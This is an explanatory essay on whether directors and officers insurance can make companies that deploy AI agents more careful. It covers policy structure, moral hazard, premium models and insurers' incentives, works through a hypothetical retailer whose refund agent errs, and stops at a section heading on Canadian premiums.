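# Can directors and officers insurance discipline corporate deployment of AI agents?

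## What directors and officers insurance covers and who pays when a company is sued

Directors and officers (D&O) insurance is liability insurance that a company buys to protect the people who run it. It pays defence costs, settlements and judgments when investors or others sue those people over their management of the company, and most policies for public companies also pay when investors sue the company itself. American companies adopted it in the 1960s, and nearly every public company there now has it. Premiums and limits in the United States are mostly private, so Baker and Griffith (2007), in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, relied on interviews with forty-one underwriters, brokers, lawyers and other people in the trade. They write that the law lets shareholders sue mainly to make managers behave better, but that an insurer typically pays.

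That has begun to matter for AI because companies are handing work to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans steps and acts through software with little or no human approval of each step. Salesforce, which sells agents for customer service, advertises that they can process refunds, reset passwords and update shipping details without human intervention, within the permissions the buyer sets. If a customer tells an online retailer that a kettle arrived broken, the retailer's agent can find the order, check the returns policy, decide that the customer is owed a refund and send the payment without an employee reviewing it.

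The retailer is the deploying company, meaning a company that uses AI agents in its own business, not the developer of the underlying model. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes agents as operating within guardrails that humans set. At the retailer, those humans are its own managers, who decide how large a refund the agent may pay without approval and who reads the logs.

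Suppose the agent starts to approve refunds it should refuse, nobody notices for two quarters, and the retailer then has to admit that its reported profits were wrong. The share price falls. Investors who bought at the higher price may bring a securities class action, claiming that false or missing information distorted the price. A shareholder may also bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its own managers. This suit would probably claim that the directors breached their duty of oversight by having no working system for hearing about such failures. For public companies, the class action is the much larger risk. Baker and Griffith put the average listed company's chance of facing one at about 2 percent a year, and higher for large companies.

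### Three kinds of cover under one limit

A typical policy for a public company has three parts, which the trade calls Sides A, B and C.

Side A pays managers whom the company cannot reimburse. Bankruptcy is the standard example, but the law can also prevent reimbursement. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, a company may reimburse a director who acted in good faith, but it may not reimburse the settlement of a derivative suit. Side A can still cover some losses that the company may not reimburse, because the state's corporate statute allows it to buy insurance "whether or not the corporation would have the power to indemnify".

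Side B reimburses the company when it protects its managers, for instance by paying their lawyers. Most claims involve Side B, according to Huskins's *D&O Insurance 101*, a broker's primer. Side C covers the company's own liability, but in a public company's policy it applies only to securities claims.

Companies usually say they buy the insurance to attract good directors. Baker and Griffith point out that this explains only Side A, which protects directors' personal assets, because Sides B and C protect the company's money.

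The limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy, and the three sides normally share one limit. A large class action against the company can therefore use up money that the managers need for their own defence. Policies deal with this partly by ranking the payments. For example, a 2012 policy form from the insurer Arch puts Side A losses first if the remaining limit will not cover everything. More than 90 percent of listed companies also have a separate policy with Side A cover only, according to *Evolving Directors & Officers Liability Environment*, a guide by NACD, an American directors' association, and Marsh, a large insurance broker.

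The retention is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays before the insurer does. Side A usually has none, while Sides B and C have retentions that can run to several million dollars. *Red Flags Everywhere* (2026), a guide from the law firm MoFo, explains that a company that accepts a higher retention generally pays a lower premium. Insurers have removed a solvent company's incentive to avoid the retention by refusing its managers any help and leaving Side A to pay the whole loss. Under Arch's form, if a solvent company could lawfully have paid and did not, the insurer pays the manager and then collects the retention from the company.

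### Who buys the policy, and which year's policy pays

At a large company, the risk manager, who reports to the treasurer or chief financial officer, usually handles the purchase of directors and officers insurance, often with the legal department and top executives. The company pays the premium, so its shareholders ultimately bear the cost. Some of the people choosing the policy are therefore protected by it and are not spending their own money.

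A specialist broker collects offers and negotiates terms, which vary widely because the industry has no standard form. The winning insurer pays the broker 8 to 12 percent of the premium, according to an estimate cited in *Changing Guards* (Verstein 2022). The broker also has to combine several insurers, since few will cover all of a large company's risk. When Baker and Griffith did their interviews, hardly any insurer offered more than $25 million in coverage to one customer, and most policies stopped at $10 million. Brokers stack these policies into a "tower". The primary insurer, at the bottom, pays first and charges the most. Each excess insurer above it pays only once losses have exhausted the layers below, usually on the same terms as the primary policy.

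Policies run for one year, and companies almost always renew with the same insurer. The cover is "claims-made", which means the policy in force when a claim is made pays for it, regardless of when the misconduct happened. If the retailer's agent misbehaves in 2026 and investors sue in March 2027, the policy in force in March 2027 pays for that suit, however long it lasts. Under Arch's form, later suits over the same facts count as part of the first claim. A company that discovers a problem before anyone has sued can also report it in detail, so that any later claim over it falls under the current year's policy.

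When an insurer renews a claims-made policy, it takes on suits over things the company has already done, provided nobody has yet complained or given notice of them. The underwriter, who decides whether to cover the company, at what price and on what terms, therefore has a reason to ask about agents deployed two years ago as well as those planned for next year. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal, the company could also lose cover for mistakes it made while its old policy had no such exclusion.

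### A $40 million settlement

Suppose the retailer's investors settle for $40 million. That is close to the 2025 average of $40.6 million in Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements*. The average was more than twice the median of $17.3 million because eight very large settlements made up over half the money that year. The retailer has a retention of $5 million, a primary policy with a limit of $15 million and an excess policy with a limit of $20 million. In practice, this much coverage would probably be split among more policies, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

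| Who pays | Settlement alone | Settlement plus $10 million of defence costs | Settlement alone, company bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $5 million | $15 million | Nothing |
| Primary insurer | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Excess insurer | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| The managers | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million, unless a separate Side A policy pays it |

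If there were no legal bills, the company would pay the retention, the insurers would pay the rest, using the full limit, and the managers would pay nothing. But there are always legal bills, and in these policies they count towards the retention and then reduce the limit. Baker and Griffith heard lawyers and claims managers at an industry conference agree that defence costs come to at least a quarter of a typical class action settlement, which here means $10 million. The first $5 million uses up the retention and the next $5 million comes out of the primary policy. That leaves $30 million of insurance for the settlement, and the company must pay the last $10 million.

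In the bankruptcy case, the claim falls on the managers alone, Side A pays without a retention, and the two insurers together still leave $5 million uncovered. Managers' own savings are most exposed in bankruptcy. The best-known examples of directors paying personally come from two of the largest bankruptcies in American history. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) reports that twelve outside directors of the telecoms company WorldCom paid $24.75 million of their own money in 2005, and ten at the energy company Enron paid $13 million, although no evidence showed that any of them had knowingly taken part in fraud.

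Such payments are very rare. Klausner, Hegland and Goforth (2013), in *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?*, collected American class actions filed between 2006 and 2010, of which 253 had settled. Where they could find out who paid, insurers covered the whole settlement in 58 percent of cases, part of it in 28 percent and none of it in 15 percent. Officers contributed their own money in 2 percent of settlements, and outside directors in none. The cases are old, and 18 percent of the suits filed were still pending when the article appeared, so a director might later have paid in one of them. But the policies described above work in much the same way today, and nothing in their design would shift more of the cost onto individuals at a solvent company.

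### Why the fraud exclusion seldom stops a payment

Policies exclude deliberate fraud, crime and illegal personal profit. They also routinely exclude claims that predate the policy, suits between the people it covers, and injuries and property damage that other insurance handles. Under Arch's form, the exclusions for fraud and illegal profit apply only after a final judgment that can no longer be appealed has established the conduct. That judgment cannot come from a case the insurer brings to contest the cover. Until there is such a judgment, the insurer advances the defence costs. One manager's fraud also does not take away an innocent colleague's cover.

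The wording of the fraud exclusion is negotiable. Some insurers have asked for it to apply when fraud has "in fact" occurred, which is easier to meet than a final judgment. Buyers' advisers push hard to require the final judgment because most securities suits allege something close to fraud and almost none reach a verdict. A settlement contains no finding of fraud, so an exclusion that requires a final judgment doesn't apply.

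This gives both sides in the lawsuit a reason to settle. Managers who lose in court could also lose their insurance, and the investors would then have to collect from people with far less money than an insurer. Verstein observes that once the two sides agree to settle, both want to describe the case to the insurer as one about covered conduct, and that insurers rarely dispute the description. A settlement requires the insurer's consent, which the insurer may not unreasonably withhold under Arch's form. If the insurer refuses a reasonable offer within the policy limit and the case then ends in a judgment above that limit, a court may make it pay the full judgment.

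Directors and officers insurance can cover settlements even after a court has found fraud, as the dispute over the fruit company Dole shows. A Delaware court found in a written opinion that two Dole executives had used fraud to let one of them, David Murdock, take the company private at an unfairly low price. That suit then settled, as did a related one by investors. RSUI, one of Dole's insurers, argued unsuccessfully that the opinion was enough to trigger the fraud exclusion. The Delaware Supreme Court also rejected RSUI's argument that insurance for fraud offends public policy. According to *Delaware Courts Issue Important D&O Insurance Decisions*, a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the court held that fraud by a company's directors and officers is insurable in the state.

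The exclusion may still give insurers some bargaining power. Klausner and colleagues found that insurers paid a smaller share when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was pursuing the same conduct, and evidence of wrongdoing tends to be strongest in those cases. They could not tell whether insurers had used the threat of the exclusion to get a contribution from the company or whether the cost of defending the SEC case had used up the policy limit.

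### Moral hazard and deterrence

Deterrence is the extra care people take because they may have to pay for harm they cause. Moral hazard is the loss of incentive to take that care when someone else would pay. The retailer's figures show how moral hazard undoes deterrence. Suppose checking the agent's refunds properly would cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the $40 million suit from 4 percent to 1 percent. Ignoring legal bills, an uninsured company would save an average of $1.2 million a year (3 percent of $40 million), so the checking would be worth its cost. An insured company bears only the $5 million retention, so it would save an average of only $150,000 a year, less than the checking costs.

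The other $1.05 million of benefit goes to the insurers, who now face fewer claims. If they return it as a lower premium for companies that check their agents, the retailer has as much reason to be careful as it had without insurance, but it has less if they charge the same premium whether or not a company checks.

Insurance doesn't absorb all the pressure on managers. Lawsuits take up their time and damage their reputations, and regulators can punish them directly. Klausner and colleagues examined 65 pairs of cases in which the SEC and private investors pursued the same people for the same conduct. In 60 of them, the SEC imposed a fine or barred someone from running a public company, but an officer also paid towards the investors' settlement in only five of those 60. Not all pressure is useful, so insurance does some good when it eases managers' fear of personal ruin. Verstein notes that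 managers with this fear may run every decision past lawyers and turn down worthwhile but risky projects. A retailer run by such managers might never deploy a good AI agent.

Still, shareholder suits are meant to deter misconduct by making the people responsible pay. Griffith argues in *D&O Insurance and the Ability of Shareholder Litigation to Deter* that insurance undermines this deterrence unless the insurer restores some constraint, whether through the price, through monitoring, or by refusing to pay some claims. In the retailer's case, the question is whether anyone selling or renewing the policy would find out who checks the refunds, and charge more if nobody does.

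## The case that insurers can make companies more careful

At the start of the nineteenth century, insurance against being sued was unthinkable because people would have considered it immoral, and the Soviet Union later banned it completely. But by 1990, insurers were making more than 90 percent of liability payments in the United States, according to Shavell, a Harvard economist, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). Shavell thinks critics too readily assume that such insurance undermines deterrence. If an insurer can see how careful its customers are and charges them accordingly, they pay for their risk of liability every year through their premiums.

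### When the insurer can see how careful a company is

Shavell's example is a business with a 10 percent chance of causing $100,000 of harm. A precaution costing $1,000 would cut that chance to 7 percent. It would prevent $3,000 of harm on average, so it is worth taking. Suppose the business buys full cover at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payments. An insurer that can observe the precaution will charge $7,000 to a business that takes it and $10,000 to one that doesn't. The business spends $1,000 to save $3,000, as it would have done without insurance, and it no longer risks a $100,000 bill. Shavell first proved the general result in *On Liability and Insurance* (1982).

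Instead of inspecting a business in advance, an insurer could refuse to pay a claim if the business had skipped a precaution that the policy required. This would give the business the same incentive to take precautions. It would be hard to do in directors and officers insurance, where buyers have bargained for exclusions that almost never apply to a settled case.

Businesses keep some incentive to take care even if the insurer can observe nothing, because they then tend to choose partial cover. With $60,000 of cover, the business would have to pay the other $40,000 of any loss itself. The precaution would save it $1,200 on average and cost $1,000, so it would still have a reason to take it. The insurer can work this out, so it charges $4,200, or 7 percent of $60,000. Full cover would cost $10,000, because a fully covered business would have no reason to take the precaution. Shavell accepts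 that partial cover will not always be enough and that care will generally fall somewhat short of the ideal.

This assumes that victims always sue and that the business can pay. A business with only $20,000 to lose would gain $600 from the precaution and would probably skip it. Someone who expects to escape liability will also take too little care. Insurance does not correct that, because a fair premium reflects only the claims the insurer expects to pay. If investors would never find out about the retailer's bad refunds, even a perfectly informed insurer would have no reason to charge for them.

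### How much of the incentive is left

Real insurers see something of how careful a company is, but not everything. A small model shows how much this matters. It uses five quantities:

- c is what the company spends on care each year.
- p(c) is the yearly chance of a successful suit, which falls as c rises.
- L is the liability if the suit succeeds.
- s is the share of L that the company insures.
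- r is the fraction of the premium that follows the company's own behaviour. The rest depends on q, the average chance of a suit among companies the insurer treats as alike.

The company's expected yearly cost is its spending on care, plus the uninsured part of the expected loss, plus the premium:

c + (1 − s) p(c) L + s L [r p(c) + (1 − r) q]

Across the whole group, the premiums still add up to the expected payments, so they remain fair. But one company's spending hardly changes q, so the company ignores that part of the premium when it decides how careful to be. It keeps spending until one more dollar of care saves it exactly one dollar:

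−p′(c) L [(1 − s) + s r] = 1

Here p′(c) is how much one more dollar of care changes the chance of a suit. It is negative, so the minus sign turns it into a benefit. Without the factor in square brackets, this is Shavell's condition for the ideal amount of care, so that factor is how much of the original incentive the company still has once it is insured. The term 1 − s comes from the losses the company bears itself, and s r comes from the premium.

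The retailer's insurers would pay $35 million of its possible $40 million settlement, so s is roughly 0.9. We can assume that every $500,000 spent on checking refunds halves the chance of a suit, which fits the earlier figures of 4 percent with no checking and 1 percent with $1 million of checking.

| Fraction of the premium that follows behaviour (r) | Incentive left | Cut in expected liability needed to justify one more dollar of care | Retailer's spending on checks | Yearly chance of a suit |
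|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | $10.00 | Nothing | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | $1.82 | $143,000 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 1.00 | $1.00 | $575,000 | 1.8% |

If the retailer had to choose between the full $1 million of checks and none, it would still pay for all of them when r is 1. If it could choose any amount, it would spend $575,000, because the next dollar would save less than a dollar.

The middle row is discouraging because a half-responsive premium restores more than half of the incentive but produces only a quarter of the spending. If r is below about 0.39, the retailer spends nothing. These spending results depend on the assumed curve, while the second and third columns hold for any curve.

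A fully responsive premium (r = 1) would also have to fall sharply as a retailer spent more on checks. With s at 0.9, the fair premium is $1.44 million for a retailer that checks nothing and $360,000 for one that spends the full $1 million on checks, a reduction of 75 percent. A 10 percent discount for good supervision would fall far short of that.

The insurer could instead leave more of the loss with the company. But if r is zero, the retailer would have to bear 55 percent of every loss to have the incentive in the middle row, which would mean giving up most of the protection it wanted to buy. The model can also overstate insurers' effect on harm because it deals only with liability, which a company can sometimes reduce without reducing the harm.

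### What insurers can do besides changing the price

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that private insurers already regulate safety in some fields, and sometimes do it better than governments. They describe the methods in a shorter version published by the Cato Institute.

Risk-based premiums are the most basic way insurers can make companies more careful. Insurers set them using application forms, site surveys, pooled industry data and each customer's claims history. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare these premiums to a tax on risk. A government rule makes every company adopt the same safeguard, whereas a premium discount lets each company decide whether the safeguard is worth its cost. To get the discount, a retailer with millions of refunds a year might pay for a second reviewer, while a small retailer might sensibly decide against it.

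An insurer that monitors a customer during the policy can base the next premium on what it observes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30 percent safer. Trout has a stake in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, although the company did not fund the paper.

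Trout credits Ben-Shahar and Logue with a longer list of tools that also includes retentions, conditions of cover and refusal to insure. Retentions affect the 1 − s term in the formula. Conditions and refusals take the decision away from the company. For example, an insurer might cover the retailer only if an employee approves every refund above $500, even if the retailer thinks those approvals cost too much. Since nearly every American public company has directors and officers insurance, refusal by every insurer would be a serious threat.

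Coaching helps companies reduce risk more for each dollar they spend on precautions. A company often can't tell how much its precautions reduce its risk, but an insurer that has paid claims for hundreds of similar companies may know. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that product liability insurers review their customers' designs, quality controls and warnings, and that pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills. Car insurers even fund an institute that crash-tests cars.

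After a loss, the insurer can investigate the claim and cancel the policy if the customer lied to get it. Checking only the applications of customers who later file claims is much cheaper than checking everyone's, and it still gives everyone a reason to tell the truth. If the retailer had written that employees review all large refunds when none did, its insurer could try to use that answer against it.

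The best evidence Ben-Shahar and Logue offer comes from workers' compensation, the insurance American employers buy for injuries at work. Insurers have long adjusted premiums to each employer's record, and there is some direct evidence that this made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. That success may not transfer easily to directors and officers insurance. An insurer can learn a lot from the record of a large employer, which has injuries every year, but a listed company that faces a securities class action about once in fifty years has almost no record to price. Ben-Shahar and Logue also suggest that insurers could play a similar role for financial statements, the subject of many shareholder suits, but they list this among the areas where insurers had not yet done so.

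### Why these insurers in particular should want to watch

Any insurer that has collected a premium gains from preventing losses. It can also win customers by finding a cheap precaution, requiring it and charging less than its rivals. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Baker and Griffith (2007) give three economic reasons to expect directors and officers insurers to monitor the companies they cover.

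The most obvious is that watching a company helps its insurer limit the moral hazard that the cover creates.

Another reason to think insurers can make companies more careful is that shareholders, who ultimately pay the premium, may benefit from having an insurer monitor the managers. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies has already spread the risk that one of them loses a lawsuit, so Sides B and C, which protect the company's money, look like poor value to that investor. They make more sense if the insurer also monitors the managers, because most shareholders own too little of any one company to do it themselves.

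The last reason is that an insurer has money at stake in its advice, which should make the advice more credible. Economists call this bonding. An insurer that recommends a useless control for the retailer's agent will have to pay if the control fails, while a consultant who recommends it still gets paid. Baker and Griffith cite earlier work on lawyers' malpractice insurance for the point that an insurer in effect guarantees its advice, which should make that advice worth more than a consultant's.

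These are reasons to expect monitoring, but Baker and Griffith's own interviews did not support that expectation. More recently, Miazad (2024) reports in *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors* that some D&O insurers are starting to monitor how boards handle climate risk.

### When insurance can do better than liability alone

In Shavell's basic model, an insurer can at best preserve the care a company would have taken without insurance. Trout asks when insurers can do better and have a net regulatory effect, meaning that their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. This is possible only if something other than insurance has distorted companies' incentives, because otherwise uninsured companies would already take the right amount of care.

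Trout lists many such distortions. A company may have too little money to pay for the harm it could cause, or may expect the government to rescue it. Competition may discourage spending on safety research that rivals can copy. People also tend to neglect very unlikely disasters. Managers who answer for quarterly results and expect to move on in a few years have little reason to prepare for such disasters. A risk-based premium helps with this last problem because it makes the company pay for a distant risk this year.

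Trout then applies the framework to the developers of the most advanced AI models and finds a lot of room for improvement, mainly on catastrophic risks. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for a few developers, with limits of about $2 billion or more, ideally from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Much of that argument does not apply to companies that deploy agents. A retailer that buys an agent to handle refunds is not racing to build the most powerful model, and its mistakes are unlikely to ruin the reputation of the whole AI industry. Trout also expects little benefit from a broad insurance requirement that includes deployers, because insurers would spread their effort over too many customers and mostly wait for claims.

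Managers' short horizons and their neglect of unlikely disasters do affect decisions about AI agents. The retailer's managers get the savings from the agent this quarter, while a lawsuit over it may never come or may come after they have left. An insurer that raised the premium now would correct a real distortion in their decisions.

In Trout's framework, whether insurers make that correction depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market. Listed companies are promising policyholders because they are large and can produce the information an insurer needs, and because insurers generally put more effort into big commercial customers than into consumers or small firms.

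The risk of shareholder suits is less promising for insurers to reduce. These suits are rare and large, which should help. Studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews find that it made companies more careful on balance about catastrophic spills and leaks, but had a weak or harmful effect on small, frequent pollution. However, insurers are most effective when liability is clear and strict, and shareholder suits involve disputed questions such as what the managers knew and when. AI agents are also changing very fast, which makes it hard to predict which precautions will work.

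Trout finds that mutual and specialist insurers prevent losses best. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on the results. In the directors and officers market that Baker and Griffith studied, by contrast, two big general insurers, AIG and Chubb, collected more than half of the premiums for primary policies. That concentration may have helped prevention a little, since an insurer that pays to make a customer safer is less likely to lose that customer to a rival that paid nothing when it has fewer rivals.

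But the tower divides the potential loss among insurers, so each has less at stake. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate amount of insurers' attention. In the $40 million settlement, the retailer's primary insurer has $15 million at stake and its excess insurer has $20 million, but either would have to pay the whole cost of sending someone to read the agent's logs.

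## The case that insurance weakens the threat of being sued

Managers help choose the insurance that protects them, and shareholders pay for it. Economists call this an agency problem, because someone acting for others can use the position for their own benefit. Baker and Griffith think it explains, at least in part, why insurers do so little to restrain the companies they cover. The retailer's shareholders might want an insurer that asks awkward questions about the refund agent and charges more if the answers are bad. The retailer's managers would have to answer those questions, so they have a reason to prefer an insurer that doesn't ask them.

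Baker and Griffith also think that managers whom shareholders barely control can buy insurance that comes without supervision, and that this insurance then weakens the threat of a lawsuit, one of the things that might have controlled them.

Managers' interest in Side A is obvious, since it protects their savings. Their interest in Sides B and C is less direct. Verstein mentions one possible reason for it: a $40 million settlement in a single year would hurt profits, managers' bonuses and perhaps their job security. Insurance replaces that shock with a steady premium that few shareholders notice. Companies may also buy this coverage for innocent reasons. Bankruptcy is expensive, so it can be sensible to insure against a loss that could cause it, and investors can judge a retailer more easily when lawsuits don't distort its results.

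If companies buy Sides B and C mainly because they fear bankruptcy, those with plenty of cash should buy little of either. If managers are buying the coverage to protect themselves, cash-rich companies will buy it anyway, especially where no large shareholder is watching. This is not easy to check because American companies don't have to publish their premiums and limits.

### What defenders of the insurance say

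The usual defence of directors and officers insurance is that able people would refuse to become outside directors without it. Verstein, a critic, accepts much of this. The average independent director of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, earned about $300,000 in 2021, while the legal costs of a complex shareholder suit can run into millions. Courts also make mistakes, so even an honest director could lose. MacMinn, Ren and Han, whom Verstein quotes, go further and argue that insurance affects whether directors accept the job but not how well they monitor the company. Even so, a company could reassure its directors by buying Side A alone.

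Another defence of insurance is that managers without it would be too cautious. Critics and defenders both expect insured managers to take more risks, but disagree about whether the extra risks are good ones. Researchers can study this by looking at how investments turn out at companies with ample coverage.

Insurance also helps to pay injured investors. If the retailer went bankrupt, its insurers could still contribute $35 million, far more than its managers could raise. The argument is weaker for a solvent retailer, which could pay the settlement itself. Its shareholders fund the premiums. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies pays a little towards every settlement and collects a little from some of them, after lawyers and insurers have taken their share. This defence of insurance therefore depends on how many settlements come from companies that could not have paid without it.

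Insurance may also encourage investors to bring weak suits. A manager spending their own money might fight a weak claim, but an insured manager can settle it and avoid a stressful day of questioning under oath. Verstein accepts that settling is sometimes cheaper for the company too, but argues that lawyers bring more weak suits because they expect an insurer to pay. This would waste money and also weaken deterrence, because the threat of a suit makes a company careful only if careful companies pay less. If a careful retailer also has to settle whenever its share price drops, it gains less from checking its refunds.

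### Paying claims now and recovering the money later

Verstein distinguishes active from passive insurance. An active insurer finds out how risky a customer is, charges accordingly and tries to stop the risk from growing. A passive insurer does little of this. It pays claims when they arrive, then recovers the money by charging that customer more. Real insurers mix the two.

In Verstein's example, one director has a 5 percent chance each year of costing the insurer $20 million, while a typical director has a 3 percent chance. An active insurer discovers the higher risk and charges $1 million a year, but a passive insurer doesn't investigate, so it charges $600,000, the fair price for a typical director.

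If the claim comes in the first year, the active insurer keeps charging $1 million a year because it already knew the risk. The passive insurer charges $1.02 million a year for the next 20 years. After 21 years, each has collected $21 million.

The total is the same, but the active insurer gives the company a much stronger incentive to reduce risk. If the company cut the director's risk to the typical 3 percent, the active insurer would reduce the premium by $400,000 a year. The passive insurer would not change the premium until there was a claim. A claim would add $420,000 a year for 20 years, or $8.4 million, so reducing the chance of one by two percentage points saves $168,000 a year on average. Because the company would wait up to 20 years for that money, the saving is worth only about $105,000 today at 5 percent interest, roughly a quarter of the active insurer's reduction.

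Verstein compares passive insurance to a line of credit. If a company had to repay its insurer in full, with interest, for every claim, it would have as much reason to prevent claims as an uninsured company. But the managers responsible for the claims may have left by the time the company repays the insurer, so passive insurance could weaken their incentives even if the company eventually bore the full cost.

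Passive insurance works only if customers stay. After the first-year claim, the insurer has collected $600,000 and paid out $20 million, and if the company leaves, the insurer never recovers the difference. A company whose claim was just bad luck would be tempted to leave, because an active rival would see an ordinary risk and offer the ordinary price. The passive insurer can't solve this by charging all its customers a little more, because its safest customers would go elsewhere, leaving it with those most likely to make a claim.

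If customers stay, as companies nearly always do at renewal, the passive insurer has the advantage because it saves the cost of investigating them and can correct a price that was too low by charging more later. It also has little reason to restrain a customer that becomes riskier. If the retailer lets its agent approve larger refunds and the chance of a suit doubles, the insurer can expect to pay out twice as much and eventually raise the premium to cover it. Verstein suggests that an insurer might even welcome the added risk, since more money would pass through its hands.

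Managers have their own reasons to prefer a passive insurer, which sets no conditions on how they run the business and delays the cost of their mistakes, perhaps until after they have left. An active insurer would raise the premium while they were still there, and the board might ask why. If the premium rises several years later, the board learns much less about who was at fault.

Managers who don't want to shop around can also justify staying with their current insurer. That insurer knows the company better than rivals do and can match any lower offer. It will let the customer go only if it thinks the rival has charged too little, so rivals bid cautiously. Switching also means negotiating new wording, arranging a new tower of policies and agreeing which insurer will pay for suits over past events.

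The result is what lawyers call a relational contract, an understanding that no court would enforce but both sides keep because they expect to continue doing business. The insurer pays claims with few questions, and the managers accept higher premiums later. The understanding would collapse if both sides knew the relationship was about to end, so Verstein wants to require companies to change insurers every five years.

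Kevin LaCroix, a leading commentator on this insurance, offers nearly the opposite explanation, which Verstein also discusses. LaCroix thinks competition is so fierce that an insurer demanding better governance will lose the customer to one that demands nothing and charges no more. Verstein replies that insurers under such pressure should be desperate to reduce claims. This reply is incomplete because an insurer could pay for prevention and then lose the customer before seeing any benefit. LaCroix's explanation implies that customers will leave for a better offer, while Verstein's implies that they will stay even when their insurer raises the premium after a claim that was plainly bad luck.

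### Preventing claims without preventing harm

Making insurers more active would not be enough if they worked on defeating claims instead of preventing the harm behind them, and an insurer gains as much from either. Suppose the agent's mistakes have a 10 percent chance each year of distorting the retailer's accounts, and investors then have a 40 percent chance of winning money. Together these give the 4 percent chance of a successful suit used earlier. The insurers would pay $35 million of the $40 million settlement.

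| What the retailer does | Chance of distorted accounts | Chance investors then win money | Insurers' average yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | $1.4 million |
| Better refund checks, costing $500,000 a year | 5% | 40% | $700,000 |
| Better legal paperwork, costing $50,000 a year | 10% | 20% | $700,000 |
| Both | 5% | 20% | $350,000 |

The paperwork's cost and effect are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures. Either measure alone would save the insurers the same amount, so they would recommend the paperwork first because it costs less. Once the retailer has the paperwork, adding the refund checks would save the insurers only another $350,000, which is less than the checks cost. Without the paperwork, the checks would have been worth buying. The paperwork reduces the company's risk from lawsuits but not its investors' risk from bad accounts.

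A real example is employment practices insurance, which American insurers began selling in 1991 and which pays when workers sue their employer over discrimination, harassment or wrongful dismissal. In *Legal Intermediaries*, Talesh (2015) studied the advice that comes with this insurance by attending four national industry conferences, holding 29 short interviews there, and reading manuals and policies. These insurers offer much more advice on preventing losses than directors and officers insurers do, but some of that advice was mainly about winning in court.

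For instance, an American employer can be liable when a supervisor harasses someone, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a supervisor. Trainers celebrated the ruling as a victory for employers. Consultants and lawyers advised employers to have few supervisors, use the title sparingly, and avoid giving many employees training that might make them look like supervisors. An employer that followed this advice might lose fewer cases while teaching fewer people how to prevent harassment.

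Conference speakers also discouraged performance improvement plans, which tell a struggling employee what to fix and warn of the consequences of failing. One speaker said jurors see such a plan as a way to set someone up to be fired, especially if the employee has already complained. Talesh points out that dropping the plans could deprive employers and employees of a useful tool. On workplace bullying, a speaker told the audience not to worry because the insurance policy would cover it.

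Talesh found that these insurers also weaken the law's punishments. To punish serious misconduct, courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, and about 25 states prohibit insurance for these damages or for intentional acts. Many policies avoid these bans by applying the law of whichever state is most favourable to coverage. Large companies can also buy a separate policy in Bermuda. The argument that insurance ensures victims get paid is weak here, because punitive damages go beyond what victims need as compensation.

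Some of the insurers' help could well make workplaces fairer, such as giving employers free access to employment lawyers and checking whether employers' written policies complied with the law. Talesh had no data on what employers did with any of the advice, so we can't tell from the study whether discrimination rose or fell.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. An insurer worried about a suit over the duty of oversight might advise the retailer's board to record a quarterly review of the agent in its minutes, and that record could help in court even if nobody had read the logs. The insurer might also advise the retailer to keep fewer records of suspicious refunds, since investors' lawyers could use them. Schwarcz and Wolff treat cyber insurance as a warning in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). Trout reports their finding that insurers have hired lawyers who bury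 damning information.

Trout adds that insurers may even resist a safety improvement if it would raise the standard of care that courts expect. If most retailers hired a second person to review refunds, the rest would look negligent. This is partly why Trout prefers clear and strict liability, which leaves less room for legal manoeuvring.

Paperwork and real care can overlap, since a reporting system may have to work to convince a sceptical judge. But a fall in claims could come from either better paperwork or more care, so testing whether an insurer's advice reduces harm would require measuring the harm directly, for example by checking a random sample of the agent's refunds.

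### Whether insurers reduce harm or only limit what they add

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often have a net regulatory effect. Trout notes that nobody disputes they sometimes do, but Abraham and Schwarcz object that insurers get credit for merely undoing some of the moral hazard they created.

In the retailer's case, a half-responsive premium would cut the yearly chance of a successful suit from 4 percent to 3.3 percent. The insurer could truthfully say its pricing had made the retailer safer, but the chance would have been only 1.8 percent without any insurance.

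Abraham and Schwarcz make a similar point about retentions, which they see as an absence of insurance rather than a tool for controlling moral hazard. Trout finds this misleading, citing a large American health insurance experiment as evidence that even a small payment can change behaviour more than its size would suggest. That evidence may not carry over to a listed company, because patients pay their part of a medical bill with their own money, while the retailer's managers would pay the retention with the company's.

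Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, raise the more troubling possibility that insurers as a group might want long-term risks to stay high because risk creates demand for insurance. They do not judge whether insurers act on this motive, and Trout cites Abraham and Schwarcz for the opposing view. The motive seems unlikely to explain why a single insurer would neglect a risky customer, because that insurer would pay the customer's claims itself but share any increase in demand with its rivals.

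The more basic objection is that insurance weakens the threat of being sued and insurers restore only part of it. This is hard to test because almost every American listed company has insurance, which leaves few uninsured companies for comparison. Researchers must therefore look to other countries or compare companies with more cover to those with less.

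## Do premiums rise for badly governed companies?

Most of the statistical evidence on premiums comes from Canada, where regulators make listed companies publish details of their directors and officers insurance. Higher premiums for badly governed companies would make managers careful only if the extra cost were large enough for them to notice and a company could recover some of it by improving its governance.

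### What Canadian companies paid

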